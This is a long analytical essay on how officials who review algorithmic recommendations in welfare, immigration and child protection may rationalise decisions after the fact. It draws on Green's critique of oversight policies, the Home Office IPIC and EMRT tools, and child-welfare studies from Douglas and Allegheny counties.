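# After-the-fact rationalisation by officials who review algorithmic decisions, and its effect on human oversight

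## What after-the-fact rationalisation is and why it matters for human review

After-the-fact rationalisation means reaching a conclusion first and finding the reasons for it afterwards. It has become a concern in public administration because many agencies now let an algorithm propose what to do about a benefit claim, a visa application or a report of child neglect, and then ask an official to check the proposal, sign the decision and write down the reasons. If the official went along with the algorithm and looked for grounds later, the file describes an independent judgment that the official never made. Neither the person affected nor a court can easily find this out.

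### From data to signed decision

A partly automated decision usually begins with data, such as an application form, payment records and perhaps entries from other departments. An algorithm checks the data against rules or patterns in past cases and produces a *recommendation*, which may be a score, a flag, a ranking or a proposed decision. The *reviewer* is the official who checks that output and makes or signs the decision. The reviewer can accept the recommendation or make a different decision, called an *override*. The agency then tells the person the outcome, often with reasons. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, pointed out that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though statutes can create one, and courts usually imply one for decisions that resemble a judge's and sometimes where fairness requires it.

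An algorithm can shape a case before the reviewer opens it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes an increasingly common arrangement in which software sorts incoming cases and so determines what kind of human attention each one gets. The UK Home Office has used such a tool to give visa applications risk ratings, which, according to Sales, had a significant effect on outcomes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives an American example. In Allegheny County, software predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and child-welfare staff see the prediction when they decide which reports to investigate.

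A *human in the loop* is a person who must act before an algorithm's output takes effect in a case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this role from that of a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and looks at overall performance. Rationalisation is mainly a problem for people in the loop, because they must account for each case. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) observed that public bodies largely used algorithms this way, as aids to officials, especially where the consequences for people were serious.

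### What the reviewer should add

The reviewer's most obvious job is to catch errors. Green read 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they call for a person to check for mistaken or biased predictions. An official can notice that the algorithm used last year's income, but only by looking at the payslips. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that when a system leaves out a relevant factor, an official who relies on its score leaves that factor out too.

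Policymakers also want judgment about the individual. Training data will never cover everyone's circumstances, and Sales wants human decision-makers kept as "safety-valves" for the people it misses, particularly in welfare and social housing, where livelihoods depend on the result. And the public needs someone to answer for the decision. Where Parliament has given a decision to a particular official, that official has to make it. Sales recalled a 1992 case in which a Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others.

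*Rubber-stamping* means approving an algorithm's recommendation without examining the case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that caseworkers might do this with the cases an AI system flags, without reasoning about them or verifying the system's answer. *Automation bias* means relying on a computer's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, and it can affect even a reviewer who looks at the file. Researchers first noticed it in cockpit crews. It leads people to miss problems when the software raises no alert, and to follow advice that is wrong. *Selective adherence* means following a recommendation more readily when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes, so a reviewer is less likely to resist a low score for a member of a distrusted minority than the same score for someone else.

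Legislators have tried to rule out empty reviews by requiring *meaningful human involvement*, a term used in the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* for the legal standard a human contribution must meet for a decision not to count as solely automated. The policies that Green collected never define "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the UK regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), similarly means that reviewers need real authority, an understanding of the basis for the output and the power to override it.

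Whether a decision is labelled solely automated matters to the claimant. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since 5 February 2026, UK law has mainly attached safeguards to solely automated decisions, which it used to ban with narrow exceptions. Those safeguards include the chance to make representations and to have a human intervene. They don't apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, so a claimant whose review only looks meaningful can lose the chance to get a real one.

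A reviewer who rationalises may meet every item on these lists. She has the authority to refuse, knows what the score measures and has read the whole file, but she read it with the answer already in mind.

### Operative, stated and good reasons

A reviewer's *operative reason* is what actually led them to the decision. Their *stated reason* is what they write in the file or tell the person affected. Neither has to be a *good reason*, meaning one that would support the decision whether or not it influenced the reviewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cites child obesity in Parliament, her stated reason is a good reason but not her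 operative one.

Philosophers would divide operative reasons further, separating the considerations a person acts on from whatever else explains the act. A red banner across the screen may make a reviewer wary without her ever treating it as evidence, but it is still an operative reason if it led to her decision. According to the encyclopedia, someone can also have two reasons for doing a thing and act on only one of them. So if a reviewer saw both a worrying score and a worrying document, someone checking the file cannot tell from that alone which of them led to her decision.

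*Rationalisation* means justifying a conclusion with a reason that was found afterwards and did not produce the conclusion. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, described it as rational action in reverse. Instead of starting from beliefs and desires and working out what to do, a person who has already acted concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. Sometimes people do this to look better to others. In the cases Cushman finds hardest to explain, they come to believe the story themselves. Psychologists have produced this effect in many experiments, so an official who rationalises is not necessarily lying.

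"After the fact" here means after the reviewer has made up her mind, which may be before she signs the decision. She can settle on a refusal when she sees the score, then look for a ground, and sign with her reasons already in the file. Courts have mostly worried about new reasons that a public body offers after someone challenges a decision, and a rule against late reasons would not apply to her. In *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what decision records must contain, Brandes (2026) argued that a reader cannot tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation. A record written at the time can also be false, and a false one passes all four automatic checks that Brandes devised for such records.

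### One file, four histories

Suppose a man claims help with his rent. An algorithm scores the claim 87 out of 100 and flags it as high risk. His tenancy agreement gives his address as Flat 2, 14 Mill Road, but his bank statement leaves out the flat number. The reviewer refuses the claim and writes that the addresses do not match, so he has not shown that he lives there. Many claims that the algorithm did not flag have the same kind of mismatch, and the agency routinely pays them. At least four different sequences of events could have produced this file.

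If the reviewer agreed with the algorithm independently, she read the documents, doubted that the man lived at the flat, and would have refused him whatever the score. She may be stricter than her colleagues, or may never have seen the unflagged files.

She may instead have relied on the score knowingly. Suppose that among claims with a mismatched address, one in fifty unflagged claims and one in three flagged claims turn out to be unfounded. A reviewer who knows these figures has grounds for treating a mismatch more seriously in a flagged file. They are better grounds for a phone call than for a refusal, since two out of three such claimants would be entitled to the money. Her stated reason is true, but it leaves out the score.

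Rubber-stamping would leave the same written record. The reviewer would see the flag, click "refuse" and pick "address discrepancy" from a menu of standard grounds without opening either document, and the wording would happen to fit the file.

She may instead have rationalised sincerely. In that case, the flag convinced her that something was wrong with the claim, and she searched the papers for twenty minutes until she found the mismatch. She now believes that the mismatch, rather than the flag, persuaded her.

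| History | What led to the refusal | Would she have refused without the flag? | The stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | The mismatch | Yes | True |
| Informed reliance | The mismatch and the score together | Probably not | True but incomplete |
| Rubber-stamping | The flag | No | Untrue; standard wording |
| Sincere rationalisation | The flag | No | Untrue, but she believes it |

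Rerunning the case without the flag, if someone could do it, would distinguish independent agreement from the other cases, but it would not distinguish informed reliance from sincere rationalisation, because the claim would probably succeed in both. The difference is that a reviewer who made an informed decision to rely on the score knows that she relied on it and can defend the weight she gave it.

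An auditor cannot rerun a real case but can compare many cases. Kazim and Tomlinson expect automation bias to be more apparent in data on patterns of decisions than in officials' own admissions. If an auditor found that the agency pays most unflagged claims with a mismatched address, the auditor would know that a mismatch does not normally lead to refusal there, but still could not tell whether the official in this case refused the claim because of the mismatch or because of the flag.

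The claimant gets a letter about his address, so he sends a corrected bank statement, but his score is still 87. If that score rests on a wrong entry in another department's records, he has no reason to ask about the entry, and his next claim may fail on another ground that a reviewer has found in the papers. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, saw a related danger in public bodies that offer retrospective justifications. In Brandes's summary, Cobbe also noted that the law may need a way for officials to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output.

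The refusal may still be correct, because the man may really live somewhere else. The example shows why Brandes separates the truth of a record from the merits of the decision. A rationalised refusal can be right, and independent review with an honest explanation doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

### Rationalising an override

Reviewers can also invent reasons for dismissing a recommendation. For example, the reviewer might decide to pay because she distrusts the software or likes the claimant, then write that the mismatch is trivial because people often leave out flat numbers. That may be a good reason, but it isn't why she decided to pay, and she might have found the same mismatch serious if she had liked the claimant less.

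So an override does not prove that the official exercised judgment. Green reports studies in which people discounted accurate algorithmic advice and relied on inaccurate advice, and evidence that American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. These findings concern the quality of the choices and leave open whether the judges' stated reasons were their actual reasons, but they suggest that a high override rate is not reassuring by itself. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* treats an official who never overrides a system, or who seems to override it at random, as evidence that meaningful oversight is missing. The inference about officials who never override seems too strong, since a reviewer with an accurate algorithm and easy cases might rightly agree with it for months.

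### Where the four views part

Opinions differ on how far rationalisation weakens human review. Green holds that review is a false safeguard, because people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes and their involvement makes a faulty system look acceptable. Others reply that officials exercise their own judgment. They can cite a study, described by Kazim and Tomlinson, in which Dutch civil servants followed advice less readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Some hold that reasons written afterwards can still justify a decision if they are good reasons. Others think the effect depends on the review procedure, and that an agency can limit rationalisation by, for example, making reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this among its measures.

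Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether people invent reasons for choices they did not make, and whether experienced officials do so in their own field. The second is whether having to give reasons makes reviewers more careful or only better at writing reasons. The third is whether a court or regulator, with little evidence besides the file, can recognise a rationalised review.

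## The view that rationalisation makes human review a false safeguard

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued that human review is a false safeguard because reviewers cannot do what oversight policies require, yet governments adopt risky algorithms on the assumption that reviewers can. This argument does not depend on rationalisation, but if reviewers also invent reasons for following the algorithm, their failures become much harder to see.

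### What the policies require and why it may not work

Of the 41 documents in the survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best-known example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are serious. Green considers this kind of rule the easiest to evade. Read literally, it stops applying as soon as any person takes part, so an agency can comply by having someone click "approve". It also doesn't cover many of the cases that worry the public, because a person usually makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare. Most of these laws let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision, but people have to know about this right, and the harm may have happened by the time they use it.

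Another 14 documents stress the official's discretion. Canada's federal government, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the impact is high. Ten of the 14 concern American risk-assessment tools, whose developers and users often defend them by pointing out that staff can override the score. Green replies that people are bad at judging algorithmic advice. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so their discretion added a racial bias.

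The last seven ask for "meaningful" involvement, in which the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs everything relevant. Most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already disagree. Helping them understand the algorithm can backfire. In experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, in one study even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Weighing everything relevant may be even harder. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. When judges, law students and lay people saw risk scores in simulated bail and sentencing decisions, they gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

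Green's evidence comes closest to rationalisation in this unnoticed shift. A judge could honestly write that she had considered the defendant's job and family, and nobody reading her reasons could tell that the score had made those factors count for less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The reasoning is also difficult to apply in practice, since a judge who did not know that the score had influenced her would still believe that she would have passed the same sentence without it.

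This evidence shows that reviewers are unreliable, but not that they are useless. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. One reviewer catches 20 of those errors but overturns 30 correct results, so 110 cases end up wrong. Another also catches 20 errors but overturns only 5 correct results, so 85 end up wrong. Both miss 80 of the algorithm's errors, but only the first produces more wrong decisions than the algorithm would alone. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which Allegheny County's child-welfare staff overrode many errors. Still, even the better reviewer in the example leaves most of the algorithm's errors uncorrected, so having her check the results is a weak argument for adopting a tool that nobody would trust to work alone.

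### Legitimacy and blame

According to Green, governments answer criticism of algorithms by pointing to human review. Austria's public employment service has an algorithm that informs decisions about what help to offer job seekers. The agency praised its objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it called the tool a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. An agency can thus end a debate about whether to use a tool at all by promising human review. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable.

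The same promise determines who takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed its operators. Although the police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective because they chose to put the technology into use. He adds that oversight policies would shift blame in this way even if reviewers were good at catching errors.

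Rationalisation would make it easier to shift responsibility onto the reviewer. A reviewer who has written her own grounds for a refusal appears to have made the decision herself. If she cites a mismatched address when refusing a rent claim, and a tribunal later decides that the mismatch meant nothing, the file will show that she misjudged the address, and her managers need not discuss the algorithm's score.

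It is less certain that human involvement reassures the people affected by a decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Some read that an algorithm would decide alone, and others that a human and an algorithm would decide together. Participants thought the human and algorithm together were more able and more benevolent than the algorithm alone, and those who rated a decision-maker's ability and integrity highly also tended to think the process fairer. Two earlier experiments in which a human supervised the algorithm had found no significant difference, and a third had results that varied with the complexity of the task. Participants in the 2025 study responded to a description of the human's role, so we do not know how they would have felt about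 a reviewer who approved everything without reading it.

Specific reasons seem to reassure people too. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany three hypothetical decisions: an asylum seeker's request to live nearer his sister, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants saw only the outcome, while others were also told that it followed the "applicable regulations", what the general criteria were, or how the criteria applied to that person. Reasons about the individual made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, but they helped automated decisions more and in some cases nearly closed the gap between the two. If people react the same way to real letters, a reviewer who finds a specific ground after deciding will make the decision look fairer than one who uses standard wording, even though the ground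 played no part in either decision.

### Why rationalisation may be worse than rubber-stamping

Since 2022 courts have made token review riskier for the organisations that use it. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a London campaign group about two Home Office tools, cites two rulings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber staff's checks on drivers whom its software suspected of fraud were no more than a "symbolic act". It reasoned that staff had not examined all the relevant information, drivers could not put their side and Uber had not shown that the staff had the necessary knowledge or training. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is bad.

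These rulings weaken the claim that nominal human involvement is enough to satisfy the law, at least in the EU. They do less to resolve Green's doubts about meaningful review. A reviewer who rationalises could still meet all the Amsterdam court's requirements. She could, for example, invite the claimant to comment after already making up her own mind.

Rationalisation is harder to detect than rubber-stamping. A manager may notice that an official approves a case every forty seconds or uses the same phrase in every file. A rationalised refusal takes longer to write and mentions a particular document. If the refusal cites a mismatch between two addresses, a manager who checks will find that they do differ. An appeal tribunal will hear arguments about the addresses and, like the claimant, may never learn that an algorithm scored the case. The reviewer cannot warn any of them that the score influenced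 her, because she believes the reason she wrote.

Such grounds are easy to find in an ordinary file. Suppose that a reviewer can check ten details in each claim, and that each detail in an honest claim has a one in ten chance of containing a harmless discrepancy. If the discrepancies are independent, a reviewer who looks for a ground to refuse a flagged claim will find one in about 65 per cent of honest claims (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Her refusals will also look like independent confirmation that the algorithm was right. An agency that judges its algorithm by how often officials agree with it, and for what reasons, could then count these wrong flags as successes and trust the algorithm more.

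But for some claimants a rationalising reviewer is better than one who never opens the file. In the same example, about 35 per cent of honest claims contain no discrepancy, so a reviewer who cannot find a ground for refusal may decide to pay, whereas a rubber-stamper would refuse. She may also find a document that changes her mind. If she does refuse, her specific reason gives the claimant something to answer, and a tribunal can overturn the refusal if the reason is weak. Rationalisation probably produces fewer wrong refusals than rubber-stamping, but those it produces are harder to detect and correct.

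### The Home Office's immigration tools

The most detailed evidence of how a system's design can encourage officials to accept its decisions comes from UK Home Office manuals and other papers. Campaigners and lawyers obtained these documents, many of them heavily redacted, under freedom of information law, and Privacy International used them in its complaint.

One of the tools is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which the Home Office first piloted in 2016. It applies fixed rules, without machine learning, to data such as nationality, health markers, criminal record and past detention, and recommends people for further action. The department has not disclosed exactly which actions IPIC recommends. Privacy International infers from the papers that they include preparing people for removal, detaining them when they report to the authorities and moving them to digital reporting.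 IPIC also selects people whose details the department can share with other public bodies, which may then charge them for hospital treatment or stop their benefits. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, included IPIC among the AI tools that the immigration system was trialling or using.

A caseworker who opens an IPIC recommendation sees information about the person's documents, family, vulnerability, reporting and any barriers to removal. For several uses, the manuals also direct her to check the department's main case databases. She can accept the recommendation without giving a reason, but to reject it she must choose one from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case", and she can usually add a comment. If she rejects it, she also has to update other systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again. Most versions let her put a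 case on hold if she gives a reason. In several versions, she has 20 days to change a rejection but only 5 to change an acceptance.

The Home Office reasonably explains that the menu of rejection reasons helps it find faults in the rules and data. But the department learns only about the faults that caseworkers notice. A caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation leaves no explanation to examine. Even the rejections were not very informative at first. When the department evaluated the pilot, it found that staff were choosing "not listed" disproportionately often.

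The other tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), was used for people on immigration bail who wore GPS ankle tags and faced deportation, mainly because of criminal offences. The Home Office must review each person's monitoring every three months. From November 2022, caseworkers entered details of the person's health, compliance with bail conditions and prospects of removal into the tool. It calculated a "harm score", which set a minimum time on the tag. For someone in the second-highest of five tiers, typically with a six-year sentence, that meant about 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months with a handheld tracker that scans fingerprints. The EMRT could recommend keeping the ankle tag or changing to the handheld device, but not ending tracking.

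A caseworker who agreed with the EMRT accepted its recommendation and filled any gaps in the form. The Home Office has blacked out the screen for rejecting a recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether caseworkers had to explain a rejection. The tool also wrote the official's reasons. When it recommended the handheld device, it produced a paragraph about harm and offending history that included the words "I have decided it is proportionate". A lawyer who later read the form could not tell whether the official had reached that judgment independently or simply left the text in place.

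IPIC works differently, because an accepted recommendation carries no stated reason. This makes rubber-stamping easy, but officials could still rationalise later, when they have to justify acting on the recommendation. To detain someone lawfully, for example, the Home Office must weigh how soon it can remove them, the risk they pose to the public and their vulnerabilities. An official could write a full and sincere assessment of a person whom IPIC had picked out, and neither that person nor a judge would necessarily learn that IPIC was involved. According to Privacy International, none of the department's policies on these enforcement steps mentions the tool.

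### The complaint and the Home Office's answer

In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International had already asked what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting them took so much less work than rejecting them. On 18 August 2025 it complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. Among other things, it argued that human review of both tools was too superficial to count, so the Home Office might be making solely automated decisions in breach of Article 22. It said the tools would also breach the new rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. It asked the ICO to investigate and to order the Home Office to stop using the tools to process data.

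Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the claims, but quoted no statement from it. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome, and the ICO seems to have published no decision by early December 2026.

The Home Office had set out its position a year before the complaint, in a dispute over the release of documents. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, that there were no targets for either, and that it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It added that an accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. The ICO agreed that IPIC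 was not an automated decision-making tool. But it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, and it did not examine how well caseworkers reviewed the recommendations.

The absence of targets addresses the suspicion that managers demand a certain rate of acceptance, but rejecting still takes extra work. According to the manual for one version of IPIC, managers are also asked to tell the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". This may be a way to find badly written rules, but a caseworker who knows about it could take it as a reason to reject less often.

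In November 2026, the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a separate system for border checks. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), errors in the data led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. Over ten days in October 2024, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. These officials had noticed errors, which counts against the bleakest account of human review. They could not get the errors corrected because of how the department had set up the system, which supports Green's point about where responsibility lies.

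### What the documents leave unknown

The papers show that the Home Office made accepting an IPIC recommendation easier than rejecting it, but not how long caseworkers spend on a file, what they look at or why they agree. The department's evaluation of the IPIC pilot recorded a higher acceptance rate than under earlier methods. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but better recommendations would also have raised the rate. The group also cites rejections that lawyers found in their clients' files, which it calls superficial because they concerned obvious obstacles, such as a missing travel document. Those rejections still show that some caseworkers looked at the case and rejected the recommendation.

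The EMRT figures are just as hard to interpret. During a period in 2023 when staff used the tool in every case, they carried out 1,768 reviews and ended tracking altogether in only 0.9 per cent of them. The tool could not recommend that outcome, which may have discouraged staff from considering it. But the law requires the Home Office to monitor people in this group unless that would be impractical or breach their human rights, so the rate might have been low even without the tool.

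It is unclear when the EMRT was in use. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter in which the department referred to a support tool in one man's review. The published extract of the letter does not give the date of that review, which could have taken place before August 2023.

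The Home Office could learn more by mixing in some recommendations it knew to be wrong, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them, and counting how many its caseworkers accepted. That would measure how far they defer to the tool. To find out whether they also rationalise, it would have to ask for their reasons and compare them with those of other caseworkers who saw the same files without a recommendation.

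## The view that officials exercise judgment of their own

Researchers who have watched officials use algorithms often report that the officials dispute scores, ignore them or act against them. This suggests that the officials' decisions, and perhaps the reasons they write down, are their own. Most of this evidence comes from American child protection, where staff decide, often within minutes, whether to investigate a *referral*, meaning a report of suspected abuse or neglect. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or send investigators into the home of parents who have done nothing wrong.

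### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied the meetings at which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, sort new referrals. The county had recently introduced a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 and, like Allegheny County's, predicts removal from home within two years. As part of a randomised trial, the county showed the score to some teams and withheld it from others. It also filmed 52 meetings. The 41 recordings that were saved properly covered 207 referrals.

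The teams worked in a fixed order. They looked up the family's history, read the new referral and discussed what to do, which took about 12 minutes on average and ranged from 1 to 40 minutes. A team with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, and was supposed to weigh it before settling on a decision. The tool used 460 pieces of historical data, mainly about the family's past contact with child protection and public benefits. It did not use the new referral, so the team always had information that the score did not reflect.

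When the score matched the team's assessment, the workers noted this and moved on. One said that a low score "sounds about right". The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Scores in the middle of the range annoyed the workers, because they had to decide whether to investigate and could not tell which choice a 12 supported. The screen also showed the removal rate for each score, from under 5 per cent for scores below 9 to 35 per cent for a score of 20. This might have helped, but the workers discussed only the score.

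The team held its longest discussions when a score contradicted its judgment, but the researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. Using logistic regression, they also found no significant association between the score and the odds of an investigation (β = −0.02 per point on the scale, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72).

The regression is weaker evidence than it looks. Its standard error of 0.04 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.06. The odds of an investigation at the highest score, 20, could therefore be anywhere from about one-sixth to about three times the odds at the lowest score, 1. The transcripts are more convincing because they show teams reaching a view, opening a score that contradicted it and keeping their view.

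### How the teams dismissed a score

Some workers argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team decided not to investigate the case of a child with a score of 19 because the county had already looked into earlier concerns about the family. Workers also thought the tool could miss a recent crisis, such as a divorce that led a parent to start drinking.

Others thought the tool gave too much weight to particular facts. In one case the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks, and the workers attributed the high score to "the alcohol". The workers gave little weight to a parent's drinking unless it endangered the child, for example if the parent drove the child while drunk.

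Workers also pointed to circumstances the tool could not take into account. A family might already have a social worker, or a parent in a custody dispute might have made the allegation. One team suspected that old allegations against a biological parent had inflated a score, although the child was now staying with a step-parent.

Many of these are good reasons, since the tool did lack the new referral, but they were guesses as explanations of the score. One worker, discussing a family with several criminal cases, supposed that the score would have been a 1 without that history, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. The county had given its staff three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

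The workers' objections would have applied equally to scores they accepted. A tool that relies too heavily on history does so even when its score matches the team's view, and a low score for a family with no record is weak evidence about a new injury. Yet nobody raised this when a low score supported a decision not to investigate. It can be sensible to examine a surprising result more closely than an expected one, but the teams also let matching scores reassure them. If they thought the tool too crude to change their minds, they should not have gained much extra confidence when it supported their view.

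Eiermann and colleagues say that the workers "rationalized" the disagreements. A worker was rationalising in the strict sense if she rejected the score because it contradicted her and only then thought of the objection that it relied on old records. If she would have discounted any score based on old records, that objection was her actual reason. The transcripts don't show which was true of any one worker, but the lack of complaints about scores that matched the workers' own judgment suggests that disagreement itself often prompted the criticism.

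The Douglas County workers did not defer to the algorithm, but they seem to have rationalised to defend their own first view. Their reasons for the original decision are a fairly trustworthy record of their thinking because they gave them before the score could have influenced them, which is why some people recommend this order of work as a remedy. Their reasons for overriding the score are less trustworthy.

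One of the two changed decisions shows how the recorded reasons could also omit a score that had an effect. A team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After a score of 16 appeared, a worker urged the others to reconsider and mentioned the child's lacerations, which might or might not have come from scratching. The team already had that evidence when it made its first decision. A file that gave the lacerations as the reason for investigating would be accurate about the evidence but would omit the score that had changed the team's mind. The score may still have been a good reason to reconsider.

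In the other case, a team had first decided against a new investigation into alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker no longer felt comfortable with that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral. Both changes were towards more investigation, which fits the results of the larger Douglas County trial. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams in that trial with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

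The researchers are cautious about generalising. They studied one county soon after it introduced the tool. The county has since updated the tool, and the teams later moved to virtual meetings. The workers knew that researchers would watch the recordings, but not what the researchers wanted to find out. The researchers could not track individual workers across meetings, so a few outspoken sceptics may account for much of the criticism. The teams also had a familiar procedure that required them to agree. An official who works alone, with the score on screen from the start, may behave differently.

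### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Douglas County study does not show whether the teams were right to trust their own judgment, because it did not follow what happened to the children. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a better test. The county introduced its own tool, which also gave scores from 1 to 20, in August 2016. For some time afterwards, database errors gave the tool zeros instead of real information about some families, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to allow the comparison.

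When the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the screen marked the referral as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Even so, they investigated only 66 per cent of marked referrals, and only 57 per cent of those that would not have been marked if the risk had been calculated correctly. Staff were therefore more likely to override the tool when it was wrong, although they still investigated most of the wrongly marked families.

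Call staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When investigators visited the homes, they opened a case in more than half of the underestimated referrals, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Allegheny County (2024) states that investigators never see the score, so they could not have been following it. But they received the same allegations as the call staff and may have shared their assumptions.

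By contrast, when a score was too high, staff investigated about as often as when it was correct, except in the top range. Human review therefore gave no visible benefit to a family with an inflated score of 13. Staff who fear missing an abused child may look harder for signs that a score is too low than for signs that it is too high.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot catch an algorithm's mistakes. To catch them, the staff needed access to the county's records, which still held the correct information about a family's history, and experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubted that people hired later would do as well. The tool displayed only a score, and they thought staff might have stopped checking the records if it had also displayed the facts behind the score, some of which were wrong.

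The staff also took some account of the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58 per cent of the referrals that it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. They seem to have corrected for many bad scores without realising that the software was faulty, probably because they were judging the allegation and the records for themselves. The study compared decisions but did not examine the reasons that staff gave, so it cannot show whether those who investigated a wrongly marked family knew that the score had persuaded them or believed that something worrying they had found in the file had persuaded them.

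### What the Allegheny staff said about their decisions

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked whether staff in the same county made the tool's effects fairer. They compared actual decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Difference |
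|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Staff using the tool produced less than half the racial gap in investigation rates that the tool would have produced alone. But the gap had been almost as small before the county had a tool, so the staff mostly prevented an increase. The smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were better, because the researchers could not say how much of the gap reflected a real difference in need.

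To find out how the staff had done this, the researchers visited the office in July 2021, where they observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. The staff's accounts resembled the arguments from Douglas County. They said they considered each referral as a whole, and that the tool scored families with a long record of contact with public services too high. One caseworker wanted to drop a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, which made a home investigation pointless. In another case, a caseworker recommended an investigation despite a score of only 11 because the referral combined alleged drug use, young children, past truancy and dental problems. She said one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

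The researchers watched these two decisions as they happened, which makes the explanations more credible than most. The interviews are weaker evidence about the earlier racial gap, because the researchers showed staff figures for decisions made three to five years before and asked what they thought of them. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

The staff's statements about race are especially hard to interpret. Four caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on a family's race, while five caseworkers said they took race into account to correct for biased reporting. Cheng and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law may lead workers not to consider race, or to say that they do not. An official who considered race to make a decision fairer could therefore have a legal reason not to say so.

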